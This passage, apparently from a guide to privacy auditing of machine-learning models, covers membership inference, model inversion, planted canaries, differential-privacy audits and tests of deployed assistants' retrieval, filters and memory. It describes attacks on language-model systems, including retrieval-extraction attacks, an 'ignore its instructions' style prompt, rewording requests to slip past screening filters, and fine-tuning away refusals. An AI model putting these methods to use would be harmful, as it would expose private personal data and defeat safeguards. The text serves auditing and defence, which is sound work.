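*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) found that access to gradients made membership inference more accurate. The gradient shows how each parameter would have to change to lower the loss on a record. Training repeatedly makes such changes for the records in the training data, which pushes their gradients towards zero. A second network, trained to recognise the resulting pattern, correctly classified 74.3% of records as members or non-members for a well-performing image classifier. A black-box attack classified 54.5% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Using activations alone gave no improvement over the black-box attack, because the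 early layers detect simple features that are not specific to the training data, and what the last layers reveal is mostly visible in the output. However, accuracy is a poor guide to performance at a low false-positive rate, and the black-box attack was much weaker than the later LiRA attack.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, challenged the assumption behind the proof. Developers usually train with stochastic gradient descent, which changes the parameters in steps of noticeable size, each based on a few records. Suri and colleagues showed that the probability of the final parameters then depends on the gradients and the Hessian, a table that describes how the loss curves around the final parameters, as well as on the loss. Their Inverse Hessian Attack uses these values, without any reference models, to estimate how far a record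 would pull the parameters and whether it pulls in the same direction as the other training records.

Suri and colleagues' attack did much better than LiRA on shopping records, slightly better on clothing pictures and slightly worse on handwritten digits. But they tested it on tiny models, and the Hessian it uses has a row and a column for every parameter, so it grows quickly with model size. An approximation that avoids building the Hessian worked about as well. The attack also needs all the other training records and performs far worse without them. Most attackers don't have those records, but a developer auditing its own model does. A black-box attack given the same knowledge had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.79 for theirs, which suggests that access to the parameters helped.

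Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, used another property of training. In theory, the parameters of some networks end up close to a weighted sum of gradients from the training records. The attacker takes a pool of candidates, calculates a gradient for each, and looks for the weights that best rebuild the model's parameters. Candidates with large weights are probably members. Golbari and colleagues compared this with LiRA on small photographs. LiRA won when its reference models copied the audited model's training settings and the attacker knew the make-up of the pool. When the attacker knew neither, LiRA lost most of its power and the white-box attack won:

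| Study | Model and data | Measure | LiRA | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and colleagues | Small network, shopping records | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Suri and colleagues | Simple classifier, handwritten digits | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| Golbari and colleagues | Image classifier, training settings and pool known | True-positive rate at 0.01% false positives | 7.59% | 3.67% |
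| Golbari and colleagues | Image classifier, training settings and pool unknown | True-positive rate at 0.01% false positives | 2.27% | 5.32% |

The white-box attack's rise from 3.67% to 5.32% may be due to the larger pool in the last test. The third row applies to an internal audit, because the developer knows how it trained the model and can build faithful reference models. The fourth row applies to an outside auditor who has only the weights and a list of candidates.

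For language models, the evidence is weaker. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) used attention values, the activations that set how much each token draws on the others. On WikiMIA, the attack flagged 87.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, with an AUC of 0.996, but a classifier can separate that test set's members from its non-members by the years they mention. In the tests by Hayes and colleagues, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7. On GitHub code, where members and non-members came from the same collection, *AttenMIA* also separated the two more clearly than earlier attacks, but the reported result was for the best of the model's many attention components.

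Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, fine-tuned models on question-and-answer pairs. To test whether a record was in the training data, they changed the parameters by one step that raises the loss on that record and measured how far the activations moved. The records outside the training data were questions about later events or questions with a wrong answer, so the attack may have detected unfamiliar or false statements rather than training data. The paper also contradicts itself, describing the movement for training records as smaller in one place and larger in another. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports that an attack using only a model's text output matched or beat the leading white-box attacks on existing test sets.

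An auditor of a small classifier should run a gradient-based attack alongside LiRA, because each finds more members than the other under some conditions. With a large language model, the auditor will probably learn more from the weights by scanning probabilities and comparing the model with its base model than by adding gradients to a membership test.

### Reconstructing a face from a classifier

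Model inversion keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient for the input instead. In CNIL's example of Mr Dupont's face, each round updates the image $x$ as follows:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \log f_\theta(\text{Dupont} \mid x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Many versions add a penalty for images that don't look like photographs.

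An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and watching the score. A 64-by-64 greyscale image has 4,096 pixels, so 1,000 steps would take about four million queries. With the weights, each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. A limit on queries can therefore protect a hosted model against this attack, but not one whose weights have leaked.

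The auditor shouldn't use the audited model to judge the result, because the image was built to score highly on that model and a meaningless pattern can do so too. In a better test, people who haven't seen the training photos use the image to try to pick out Mr Dupont from ten photographs of men of similar age and appearance. If they succeed much more often than one time in ten, the model has revealed what he looks like, even if the image matches no single training photo.

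Golbari and colleagues describe earlier attacks, based on the same theory as theirs, that reconstructed dozens of training images almost pixel for pixel from a network's parameters. Those attacks worked only on simple networks trained on at most a few thousand examples, but a hospital's classifier for a rare disease could have a training set that small.

Inversion is harder with text than with images, because a token can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel can. An auditor who has the weights can search for a prompt that makes a claimant's diagnosis more probable, using gradients to choose which tokens to replace. A long enough search may find a prompt that produces almost any text, so the auditor has to run the same search on letters that were held out of training and compare the results.

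### Models with published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the tests in this section. The downloaded file doesn't include the filters, query limits and logs of the developer's service. Users can also remove a model's refusals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* cites studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A test through the developer's chat service would therefore measure protections that an attacker can avoid. The EDPB expects companies to consider attackers with direct access to the model.

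The developer should scan the model before publishing it, because deleting the file later won't delete other people's copies. Outsiders can audit it afterwards without permission, as the researchers did with the books. That audit used 394 days of computing time on graphics processors. But outsiders usually lack the training data. If the insurer published its model, a claimant could test their own letter but could not find out which of the other 200,000 letters leak.

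### Giving auditors access to a private model

If the weights are private, an outside auditor needs the developer's cooperation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors should have white-box access even to systems that the public can reach only through an interface. Through the interface alone, an auditor can't test the model separately from its filters, so a clean result may depend on a filter that the developer later changes. Queries can show that a failure exists but can't rule out others, since nobody can try every input. Many black-box attacks are slower substitutes for white-box ones, or were developed using a public model's weights and then reused on a private model. Fine-tuning can also bring out what safety training has only hidden, including memorised data.

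The opposing view is that black-box tests should be the minimum. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they show how a system will behave in practice, work on any type of model and avoid some risks of deeper access. The paper does not settle when auditors need deeper access. The insurer needs both kinds of test, because claimants can use only the interface, while someone who stole the model would have its weights.

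Developers' main objection is confidentiality. An auditor with the weights could leak them, exposing trade secrets and allowing misuse. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* offers three kinds of reply:

- **Remote execution.** The auditor runs tests on the developer's servers without copying the weights, and can first write and debug them on a mock model and mock data.
- **Secure rooms.** The auditor works on the developer's premises with full access. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities on a similar basis.
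- **Legal duties.** Contracts and law can punish leaks and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors. Developers already accept a comparable risk from their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

Remote execution could let an auditor rebuild the parameters from some results, such as the products of weights and activations, so the developer needs a way to object to particular requests and someone has to settle disputes. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem, according to the paper. Secure rooms avoid much of this but cost more.

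A privacy audit often needs less than full access. CNIL asked companies applying to test PANAME whether they could load the model directly into memory, offer it through an internal interface, or supply predictions calculated in advance. Predictions calculated in advance are enough for a probability scan, which needs only the token probabilities for each letter, but not for inversion, where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

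The insurer could run the scan on its own servers and give an outside auditor a record number, a type of detail and a probability for each result, but not the letters themselves. To check that the insurer scanned the right model, the auditor could choose some letters at random, watch the insurer scan them again, and compare a sample of the model's answers with those of the live assistant while retrieval and filters are off.

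## Planting test records and checking differential privacy

Tests on real records are hard to interpret if the records in the training data differ in date or style from those outside it. An auditor who can add data before training can avoid this problem by writing artificial records, called canaries, and choosing at random which ones to include. The included and excluded canaries then differ only by chance, so any systematic gap in the model's behaviour between them must come from training.

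The insurer could run such a test the next time it fine-tunes its model:

1. **Generate the records.** The auditor writes 2,000 claim letters about invented people, each with a random account number.
2. **Flip a coin for each letter.** The auditor plants the letters that land heads among the real ones, keeps the rest aside, and stores the list where the developers can't see it.
3. **Train the model.** The developers use the same settings as for the real model, because small changes in these settings can greatly alter how much a model memorises.
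4. **Score all 2,000 letters.** The score can be any membership score, such as the fall in loss between the base model and the fine-tuned one.
5. **Compare the two groups.** If the planted letters score higher than chance would explain, the model has retained something about them.

Planted letters contain no real person's details, so the auditor can log them in full and repeat some to see how repetition affects leakage. Auditors also plant invented data in prompts and retrieval stores to test the system around the model.

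Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, advise planting records in the run that produces the final model. The audit tests the model that people will use, and the developer doesn't have to train a second one. But the assistant may later write about claimants who don't exist, and too many odd records make a model worse. An insurer that can afford a second run can instead plant the letters in a copy trained with identical settings and discard it afterwards.

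### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure for planted secrets such as account numbers. They compare the secret with every other secret of the same format that the auditor could have planted, and rank them all from most to least probable under the model. The exposure of the planted secret is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

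where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible secrets. For a random nine-digit number there are a billion. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum for that format. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is about 20 bits, so someone using the model would need 1,000 guesses to reach it instead of 500 million on average. A number that the model never saw has a one in two chance of reaching 1 bit and about one in 1,000 of reaching 10.

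Scoring a billion candidates is slow, so the auditor can score a random sample. If none of a million random numbers is more probable than the planted one, its exposure is probably 20 bits or more. To estimate higher exposures, Carlini and colleagues fitted a curve to the sampled losses and calculated the fraction of the curve that lay below the planted number's loss.

Exposure does not measure how often the model will output the secret. In one experiment, the planted number, 281265017, ranked first among all one billion candidates, but greedy decoding would have missed it because the model's most probable first digit after "The random number is" was 0. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore measures recovery separately from exposure. Exposure values also can't be compared across formats, because a four-digit PIN can reach only about 13 bits even if the model has memorised it perfectly.

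Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google tool that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and is trained on the emails of millions of people. They planted phrases of random words between one and 10,000 times among a billion sequences. The rarest phrases had negligible exposure, and those planted 10,000 times reached about 10 bits, too little for extraction. However, a much smaller model, trained on 5 megabytes of financial news plus a single sentence containing a social security number, could complete the number from its first two to four digits. It had gone through its data many times, while Smart Compose had been trained on each phrase far less often. A developer can use such results to limit how often a unique phrase may occur in the training data.

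### What differential privacy promises

Planted records measure how much a model retained, while differential privacy limits it in advance. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The probabilities reflect the randomness in training. Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how much more or less probable any group of models can become when one person's record is added or removed. Delta ($\delta$) is a small allowance, such as one in 100,000, for rare results that break the limit. The "record" has to cover everything the dataset holds about a person. If the insurer applies the definition to single letters, a claimant with 16 letters gets weaker protection than a claimant with one.

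A small epsilon is a strong guarantee, but the protection weakens quickly as epsilon grows. With delta at zero, these are the best results that any attack on one record could achieve, whatever the attacker knows:

| Epsilon | Largest change in probability ($e^\varepsilon$) | Chance of guessing the coin flip correctly | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 0.11% |
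| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 55 times | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Developers usually train differentially private models with DP-SGD. Each training step limits the size of every record's gradient, so that no record can change the parameters too much, and then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. Adding up the possible leakage over all the steps gives a proven upper bound on epsilon.

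The noise added for differential privacy makes models less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60% at an epsilon of about 1, that exceeding 80% took an epsilon of about 8, and that models without differential privacy exceed 99%. Developers therefore often settle for an epsilon that guarantees little by itself and hope that the real leakage is lower than the proof allows.

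### Measuring epsilon with an attack

An audit uses the definition in reverse. Take $S$ to be all the models on which the auditor's test would flag a certain record. If the record was in the training data, the probability of $S$ is the test's true-positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability of $S$ is the false-positive rate (FPR). The definition then becomes $\text{TPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$, and rearranging it gives

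$$\varepsilon \geq \ln\left(\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}\right)$$

Suppose the insurer's auditor flags 60 of 1,000 planted letters and 10 of 1,000 left-out ones. With a delta of one in 100,000, the estimate of epsilon is ln(6), or about 1.8. These counts are small, and another set of coin flips might have given 52 and 14, so the auditor calculates 95% confidence intervals, usually with the Clopper-Pearson method, which is exact for counts of this kind. The true-positive rate could be as low as 4.6% and the false-positive rate as high as 1.8%. These two values give a lower bound on epsilon of about 0.9, which is what the auditor reports.

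Without the intervals, the formula can give absurd results, such as an infinite epsilon for a test with one correct flag and no false alarms (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022, *Debugging Differential Privacy*). The intervals also limit what an audit can detect. With 1,000 letters in each group, even a test that sorted all 2,000 correctly could establish only that epsilon is at least 5.6, so the insurer could not use an audit of that size to disprove a claimed epsilon of 8.

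The auditor has to set the threshold for flagging a letter, along with the other rules of the audit, before looking at the letters that count toward the result.

### Auditing with a single training run

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used this approach to examine DP-SGD. They borrowed from data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful records to a training set, and planted records designed to have an unusually large effect on the model. Such audits train the model hundreds of times, with and without a chosen record, and count how often the test flags the record as present. This much training is feasible for a small classifier but takes far too much computation for a large language model.

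The formula assumes independent trials, but the 2,000 letters in the insurer's example above are not independent, because they all shape the same model's parameters. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proved that a version of this shortcut, planting many records in one model, is valid. The auditor flips a coin for each record to decide whether to include it, trains the model once, and guesses the outcome of each flip from the scores, abstaining where the score is unclear.

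Before the auditor sees the model, the odds that a letter is in the training data are even. If delta is zero, differential privacy allows the model to change these odds by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, even for someone who knows all the other flips. Each guess is therefore correct with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

The auditor is no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than if the guesses were independent and each had that success rate. Suppose the insurer's auditor guesses that the 70 highest-scoring letters were in the training data, and 60 of them were. If epsilon were 1, each guess would be right at most 73% of the time, and 60 or more correct guesses would be very unlikely. The largest epsilon that the auditor can rule out at 95% confidence is about 1.2. This is higher than the 0.9 from the two intervals, mainly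 because the auditor now has to allow for error in only one proportion.

Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a proven epsilon of 4. Using one run and access to the intermediate parameters, they measured an epsilon of at least 1.8. The planted records lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) suggests that for some training methods, one-run audits give estimates below the true epsilon no matter how many records the auditor plants.

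### When the claimed and measured values differ

If the measured lower bound is higher than the claimed epsilon, the proof or the code is wrong, apart from the small chance of error that the confidence level allows. Tramèr and colleagues found such a case in published code for backpropagation clipping, a new training method. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with an epsilon of 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art.

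The researchers took a picture from the test set, gave it the wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern to one corner. They trained 100,000 models with the picture and 100,000 without it. Their loss threshold flagged 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of the others. The confidence intervals gave a true-positive rate of at least 4.49% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.27%, so epsilon was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. They had chosen the picture and the threshold using other models, which they then discarded. They trained so many models mainly to show how large the error was. A thousand models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

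The cause was a single mistake about averaging. The code divided the maximum effect of one record by the number of records in a batch, 4,096, although an earlier step had already accounted for the averaging. It therefore added only 1/4,096 of the noise required. The developers accepted the finding and began to correct the code. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar errors in other implementations, and they recommend that developers add a quick check that the total gradient of a batch is never larger than the batch size times the maximum effect of one record. The faulty code exceeded this limit.

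*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) urges developers to include audits in their routine software tests. An audit of the finished model may miss an error in one component of a long process. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) therefore proposes a grey-box "privacy debugger" that developers can use while writing code.

A measured value below the claimed one is harder to interpret, because the proof may overstate the leakage or the attack may be too weak. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step, while most real attackers see only the final version. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, strengthened the attack. The proof holds for any starting parameters, so they chose the worst ones they could construct. Against a proven epsilon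 of 10, they measured 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10 with samples of 1,000 records, closer than earlier audits with similar access. On the full datasets they measured 6.48 and 4.96. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) gives a third reason for such gaps, which is that the statistics that convert an attack's success into an epsilon lose precision at high values.

Modi and colleagues brought the measured epsilon close to zero without changing the proven one. Their training method removes records that look like outliers, as planted records usually do. This may protect unusual people's records too, since real attacks also work best on them. Existing planted records may also be unable to detect the leakage that remains, and the researchers leave both possibilities open. Ordinary data cleaning could accidentally have the same effect. If a filter for strange text deletes the insurer's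 planted letters before training, the audit will find no leak, so the auditor should check that the letters reached the model.

Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, give a theoretical reason to suspect that current attacks are too weak. Attackers learn what is normal from reference data, and existing attacks can't benefit from much more of it than the model's own training set contains. The researchers studied a very simple "model", the average of many people's measurements with some noise added. In some cases, an attacker who doesn't know how the measurements vary together needs a number of reference samples on the order of

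$$n + n^2\rho^2$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the data and $\rho$ is the size of the noise relative to the natural spread. With 10,000 people and a $\rho$ of 0.1, that is about a million samples. An attacker with a million samples could then succeed where every attack limited to about 10,000 fails. Nobody has shown that the same holds for neural networks, but an insurer with 200,000 letters in its training data and many millions in its archive should be careful about concluding that a failed membership test proves safety. A valid differential privacy proof covers attackers with any amount of reference data.

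### Choosing which records to plant

The choice of planted records limits how much leakage an audit of a language model can detect. A letter that resembles thousands of others barely changes the model, while a string of random tokens may be too strange for a lightly fine-tuned model to learn. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), Panda, Tang and colleagues argued that simple planted records had made earlier audits of language models too weak, and they designed more effective records. One design joins two tokens that each occur once in the fine-tuning data but never next to each other. The model has almost no other reason to expect the second token after the first, so even slight memorisation is detectable. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses an algorithm to design planted images. Combined with newer statistical methods, these images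 gave lower bounds on epsilon several times higher than those in earlier work, although the gains were inconsistent at an epsilon of 1, where the noise hides most of the signal.

To make planted records that look more like real data, Mitchell and colleagues had Gemma 3, an open Google model, write business emails in the style of the Enron collection. They used a high temperature, which made the emails unusual, though most still resembled emails. They planted 3,000 in the fine-tuning data and kept another 3,000 out. In membership tests on the fine-tuned model, the strongest of these emails were easier to detect than real emails, random tokens, filled-in templates or Panda's token pairs.

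The best temperature depended on the test. Very strange emails were easiest to detect, but moderately strange ones were easiest to extract, because a model rarely generates very improbable text. An auditor who wants to test both detection and extraction should plant both kinds. The right level of strangeness also depends on how the developer fine-tunes the model. When the researchers trained only a few added parameters, the models best memorised text close to the base model's own style, while models with more trainable parameters could memorise stranger text.

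The choice of planted records can decide whether a model passes an audit. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model with DP-SGD but added so little noise that the proof guaranteed practically no privacy. With every older kind of planted record, the measured leakage stayed below their warning level, an epsilon of about 1.1. Only some of their own planted emails exceeded it. An auditor relying on the older kinds would have approved an unsafe noise level.

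### Models that are already trained

Auditors cannot plant records once training has finished, but some training data already contain strings that serve the same purpose. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses strings that a known procedure generates at random or nearly so, such as shortened web addresses, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and the hashes that programmers use to identify files. The auditor finds a real identifier in the training data, generates new ones in the same format, and checks which of these strings, real or generated, the model assigns the highest probability. The generated strings serve as records left out of training, because each could equally well have appeared in place of the real one.

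This resembles exposure, but with a small set of candidates and a proof that converts the results into an epsilon. The proof applies to datasets in which one identifier replaces another, a slightly different definition from the one above. If the auditor compares each real identifier with $c - 1$ generated ones, the probability of picking the right one is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{c - 1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

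Adding candidates for each identifier makes high values of epsilon easier to tell apart. With 197 identifiers and pairs of candidates, an epsilon of 5 allows about 196 correct answers and an epsilon of 8 about 197, too close for any audit to distinguish. With 32 candidates for each identifier, the figures are about 163 and 195. Rossi and colleagues used 197 identifiers from computer code to audit Pythia models they had fine-tuned with DP-SGD. Sets of 8 and 32 candidates gave higher lower bounds on epsilon than pairs when epsilon was large, but smaller sets worked better when it was small.

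The same strings can show whether a developer trained on a particular dataset. With 100 identifiers from each dataset, the method recognised every training dataset the researchers tested on three Pythia models and OLMo 7B, and it didn't wrongly flag any of the data left out of training. The signal from a single identifier was weak, with an AUC of 0.59 across the Pile on the largest model, so the test needs many of them. As with published articles, when an identifier appears on several websites, the test can't show which one it came from.

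The generated strings must follow the real format exactly. When the researchers deliberately used the wrong capitalisation, the test flagged data that the model had never seen. The insurer could apply the method to its claim numbers if its software assigns them at random. If the numbers contain the year or the branch, the auditor has to copy those parts and randomise only the rest. If the data contain no randomly assigned strings, the auditor could instead use Cebere and colleagues' correction for records that were not assigned at random, although it relies on estimated probabilities.

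### Auditing synthetic data

Some organisations keep the model private and release only synthetic data, which consists of artificial records generated by the model. The insurer might give a university 100,000 claim letters written by its fine-tuned model. Even if the claimants in them are fictional, the letters can still contain information about real claimants.

*The Canary's Echo* showed that an attacker who sees only a model's synthetic text can infer which records the model was trained on. Planted records designed for testing a model directly were less effective, because a string that the model memorises but never writes has little effect on its output. The simplest attacks look for synthetic texts that resemble the planted record. A stronger attack counts how often words follow one another in the synthetic data and checks whether these counts make the planted record more probable.

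Mitchell and colleagues looked for fainter traces of planted emails. After planting their emails, they had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 synthetic emails, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on those alone. They tested this second model as if it were the original, comparing its loss on the planted emails with its loss on the ones left out. The second model never saw a planted email, so any difference had to come through the synthetic data.

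This attack was much stronger than counting word pairs, and it correctly completed the endings of some planted emails. It was clearly weaker than attacking the original model, so keeping that model private gave real protection. The experiment repeated each planted email ten times and used a single size of synthetic dataset, so leakage may differ for a larger release or for records that occur once. The attack also tests only one set of synthetic texts. If the insurer generates another 100,000 letters for a second university, the auditor has to test the new letters, and test both batches together if the two universities might share their letters.

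## Testing the deployed system: retrieval, memory, tools and inferences

The insurer's claimants use the model only through a system that searches the claims database and adds a prompt that the insurer wrote. The system often also keeps a memory of earlier chats and filters the answers. A model that has memorised no personal data can still reveal a stranger's diagnosis if the search puts the stranger's file into its prompt. But a filter can hide account numbers that the model has memorised.

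To separate these cases, the auditor sends the same questions under four settings, with the same number of outputs each time:

| Retrieval | Filter | What a leak in this run means |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Users can get the data today |
| On | Off | If the first run was clean, only the filter protects the data |
| Off | On | The model has memorised the data, and the filter misses it |
| Off | Off | The model has memorised the data |

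### The retrieval store

Most retrieval systems cut documents into short passages, called chunks, and convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system converts the user's question in the same way, finds the chunks with the closest embeddings and adds them to the prompt. Because this search selects chunks only by similarity of meaning, a claimant's question can retrieve passages from anyone's file unless the developers add a permission check.

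The auditor can test the check with invented people:

1. **Add the people.** The auditor enters 50 invented claimants, each with a random policy number and a diagnosis, through the same forms and imports that real claims use.
2. **Open two accounts with different rights.** One belongs to an invented claimant, the other to a handler who may see only some of the claims.
3. **Ask for permitted records.** If the assistant can't find a claimant's own file, its failure to find someone else's is no evidence of protection.
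4. **Ask across the boundary.** The requests use names, claim numbers and descriptions ("the cyclist hit on Mill Lane"), in every language that customers use.
5. **Search the answers and the retrieved chunks** for the planted details.
6. **Ask about people who don't exist.** If the assistant refuses to discuss real claimants but says it has no record of the others, the refusal reveals who has made a claim.

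The first step matters because a permission check can work correctly and still rely on wrong labels. In the prototype described in *Context Kubernetes* (2026), one missing field in a connector's settings sent human resources documents to sales agents in most queries, while every permission check passed. An auditor who loaded correctly labeled records straight into the database would have missed this fault.

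The fifth step covers systems that fetch chunks before checking permissions. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which this design exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. In another study it reviews, moving the check into the database cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. If both rates come from 1,000 queries, the difference is two leaks, which could be chance. A better argument for the database check is that unauthorised text never leaves the database.

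Some stores are deliberately open to all users, such as a library of past letters for claims handlers. The risk is that somebody copies the whole library. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six published attacks against 14 language models and four document collections, with 200 queries per attack. Each attack has one part that steers the search towards new chunks and another that tries to make the model repeat them. The researchers measured the number of different chunks leaked as a share of the most that 200 queries could have retrieved.

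This share was close to the fraction of possible chunks the attack retrieved multiplied by the fraction of queries in which the model repeated them. One attack on a collection of Enron emails retrieved about 87% of the possible chunks whichever model was answering. Gemini 3 Flash repeated retrieved text in 88.5% of queries, which gives a product of 77%, and the measured leakage was 72.3%. Qwen3-235B repeated retrieved text in only 0.5% of queries, and the measured leakage was 0.5%. An auditor who records both rates will notice that the second system looks safe only because its model ignored the instruction, and that this protection could vanish when the operator changes models.

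A single attack is also a poor test. The most effective attack on Gemini 3 Flash extracted 88.3% of the possible Enron chunks, but the same attack extracted only 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3, where a different attack reached 64.4%. Models that follow instructions better tended to leak more, although the correlation was moderate (0.58).

Finally, the auditor deletes an invented claimant's record and repeats the search. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which deleted embeddings stayed in the index until the operator rebuilt it, and an attacker could turn them back into approximate text. The attack recovered almost nothing from unprotected clinical notes, because the attack tool handled medical language badly. A low recovery rate is therefore evidence of protection only if the attack works on an unprotected copy.

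### Examples placed in the prompt

Developers often put sample cases in a model's prompt to show it how to do a task. The insurer might include ten real claims with the correct decisions, and the model would then receive those ten people's details with every user's question.

Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, test for leakage with planted records. In each run, a coin flip decides whether a planted example, such as a random string of characters, replaces one of the existing examples. The auditor sends a question designed to make the answer depend on the planted example, then guesses from the answer whether it was there. Accuracy of 50% means no measurable leak, and 100% means a complete one. The true- and false-positive rates also give a lower bound on epsilon, as they do for planted training records.

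The researchers tried three defences of increasing strength. The strongest used GPT-5 to check each answer and replace it with "None" if it contained sensitive information. This stopped a conventional attack that told the model to ignore its instructions and release its data, but not the researchers' own attack, which succeeded completely against every defence on all the models in that comparison. Their attack asked only for a particular label if the planted example was present, and the label looked harmless, so the check did not remove it.

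This is a membership test, because the attacker must already know the planted string. The insurer's simplest remedy is to replace the ten real claims with invented ones.

### What an output filter stops

Filters work best against exact copying. Liu and colleagues built a test system with 192 documents and a filter that removed any text sharing eight consecutive units (an 8-gram) with a protected document. Without protection, the models copied 20-token passages in 64% to 89% of the cases where quotation was forbidden. The filter reduced this to zero. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48% of the hidden facts from a system using Qwen3-8B. The auditor has to score facts as well as wording, because a paraphrase can also disclose a claimant's diagnosis.

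Filters on incoming questions can also miss requests that are reworded or written in other languages. When Zhang and colleagues added a model that screened requests, leakage from the six attacks fell from between 7% and 58% to 2% or less. They then reworded the requests to look like harmless tasks, and up to 59.6% of the possible chunks leaked. With a second filter that blocked answers too similar to the retrieved text, up to 30% still leaked. One screening filter in Liu and colleagues' review blocked extraction requests in English but left a leakage rate of 7.5% in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

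The auditor can measure how well a filter works by saving each answer before and after filtering. Suppose 1,000 requests across the boundary produce 80 leaks before the filter and 8 after it. Users are exposed to 8 leaks, but could be exposed to as many as 80 if the filter failed or the operator changed it. The auditor should also run 1,000 ordinary requests through the filter, because an operator is unlikely to keep using one that blocks half of the legitimate answers. A provider that relies on filters to argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to its system needs these figures too.

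### Whether a flow of information suits its context

A filter that blocked every diagnosis would also stop the assistant from helping a doctor assess an injury claim. Most studies of memory and agents therefore score leaks by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient can expect to share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer.

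*PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists five features that define a flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the principle under which it is shared, such as confidentiality. If the insurer's assistant sends Anna Berg's diagnosis in confidence to the doctor assessing her claim, the flow is appropriate. Sending it to the garage repairing her car would be a violation, even though only the recipient has changed.

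Some tests use a different standard. According to *PrivacyFlow*, the 2025 benchmark AgentDAM puts sensitive data in an agent's task and counts any use of it as a leak, whoever receives it. That rule is easier to apply, but it measures whether the agent uses unnecessary data and treats a disclosure to a doctor the same as one to a garage. An auditor should decide which rule applies to each test before running it.

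### Memory and sessions

To test whether an assistant's saved notes about one user can reach another, the auditor uses one account to tell the assistant a distinctive invented fact, ends the session, and asks about the fact from a second account. The auditor should also try this with both sessions open at once, since the 2023 ChatGPT fault exposed some users' details to others without any error by the model.

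Group chats are harder, because several people legitimately share some facts. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) allows a saved item into a conversation only if everyone present belongs to the item's original audience. A fact from a group chat with Alice and Bob can appear in a later private chat with Bob, but a fact from a private chat with Alice can't appear in Bob's chat or in the group. If the system can't identify who is present, it allows only public items. The study checks the exact text that enters the model's prompt, which is a stricter test than reading answers, because a model may have Alice's secret in its prompt and not mention it until a later question.

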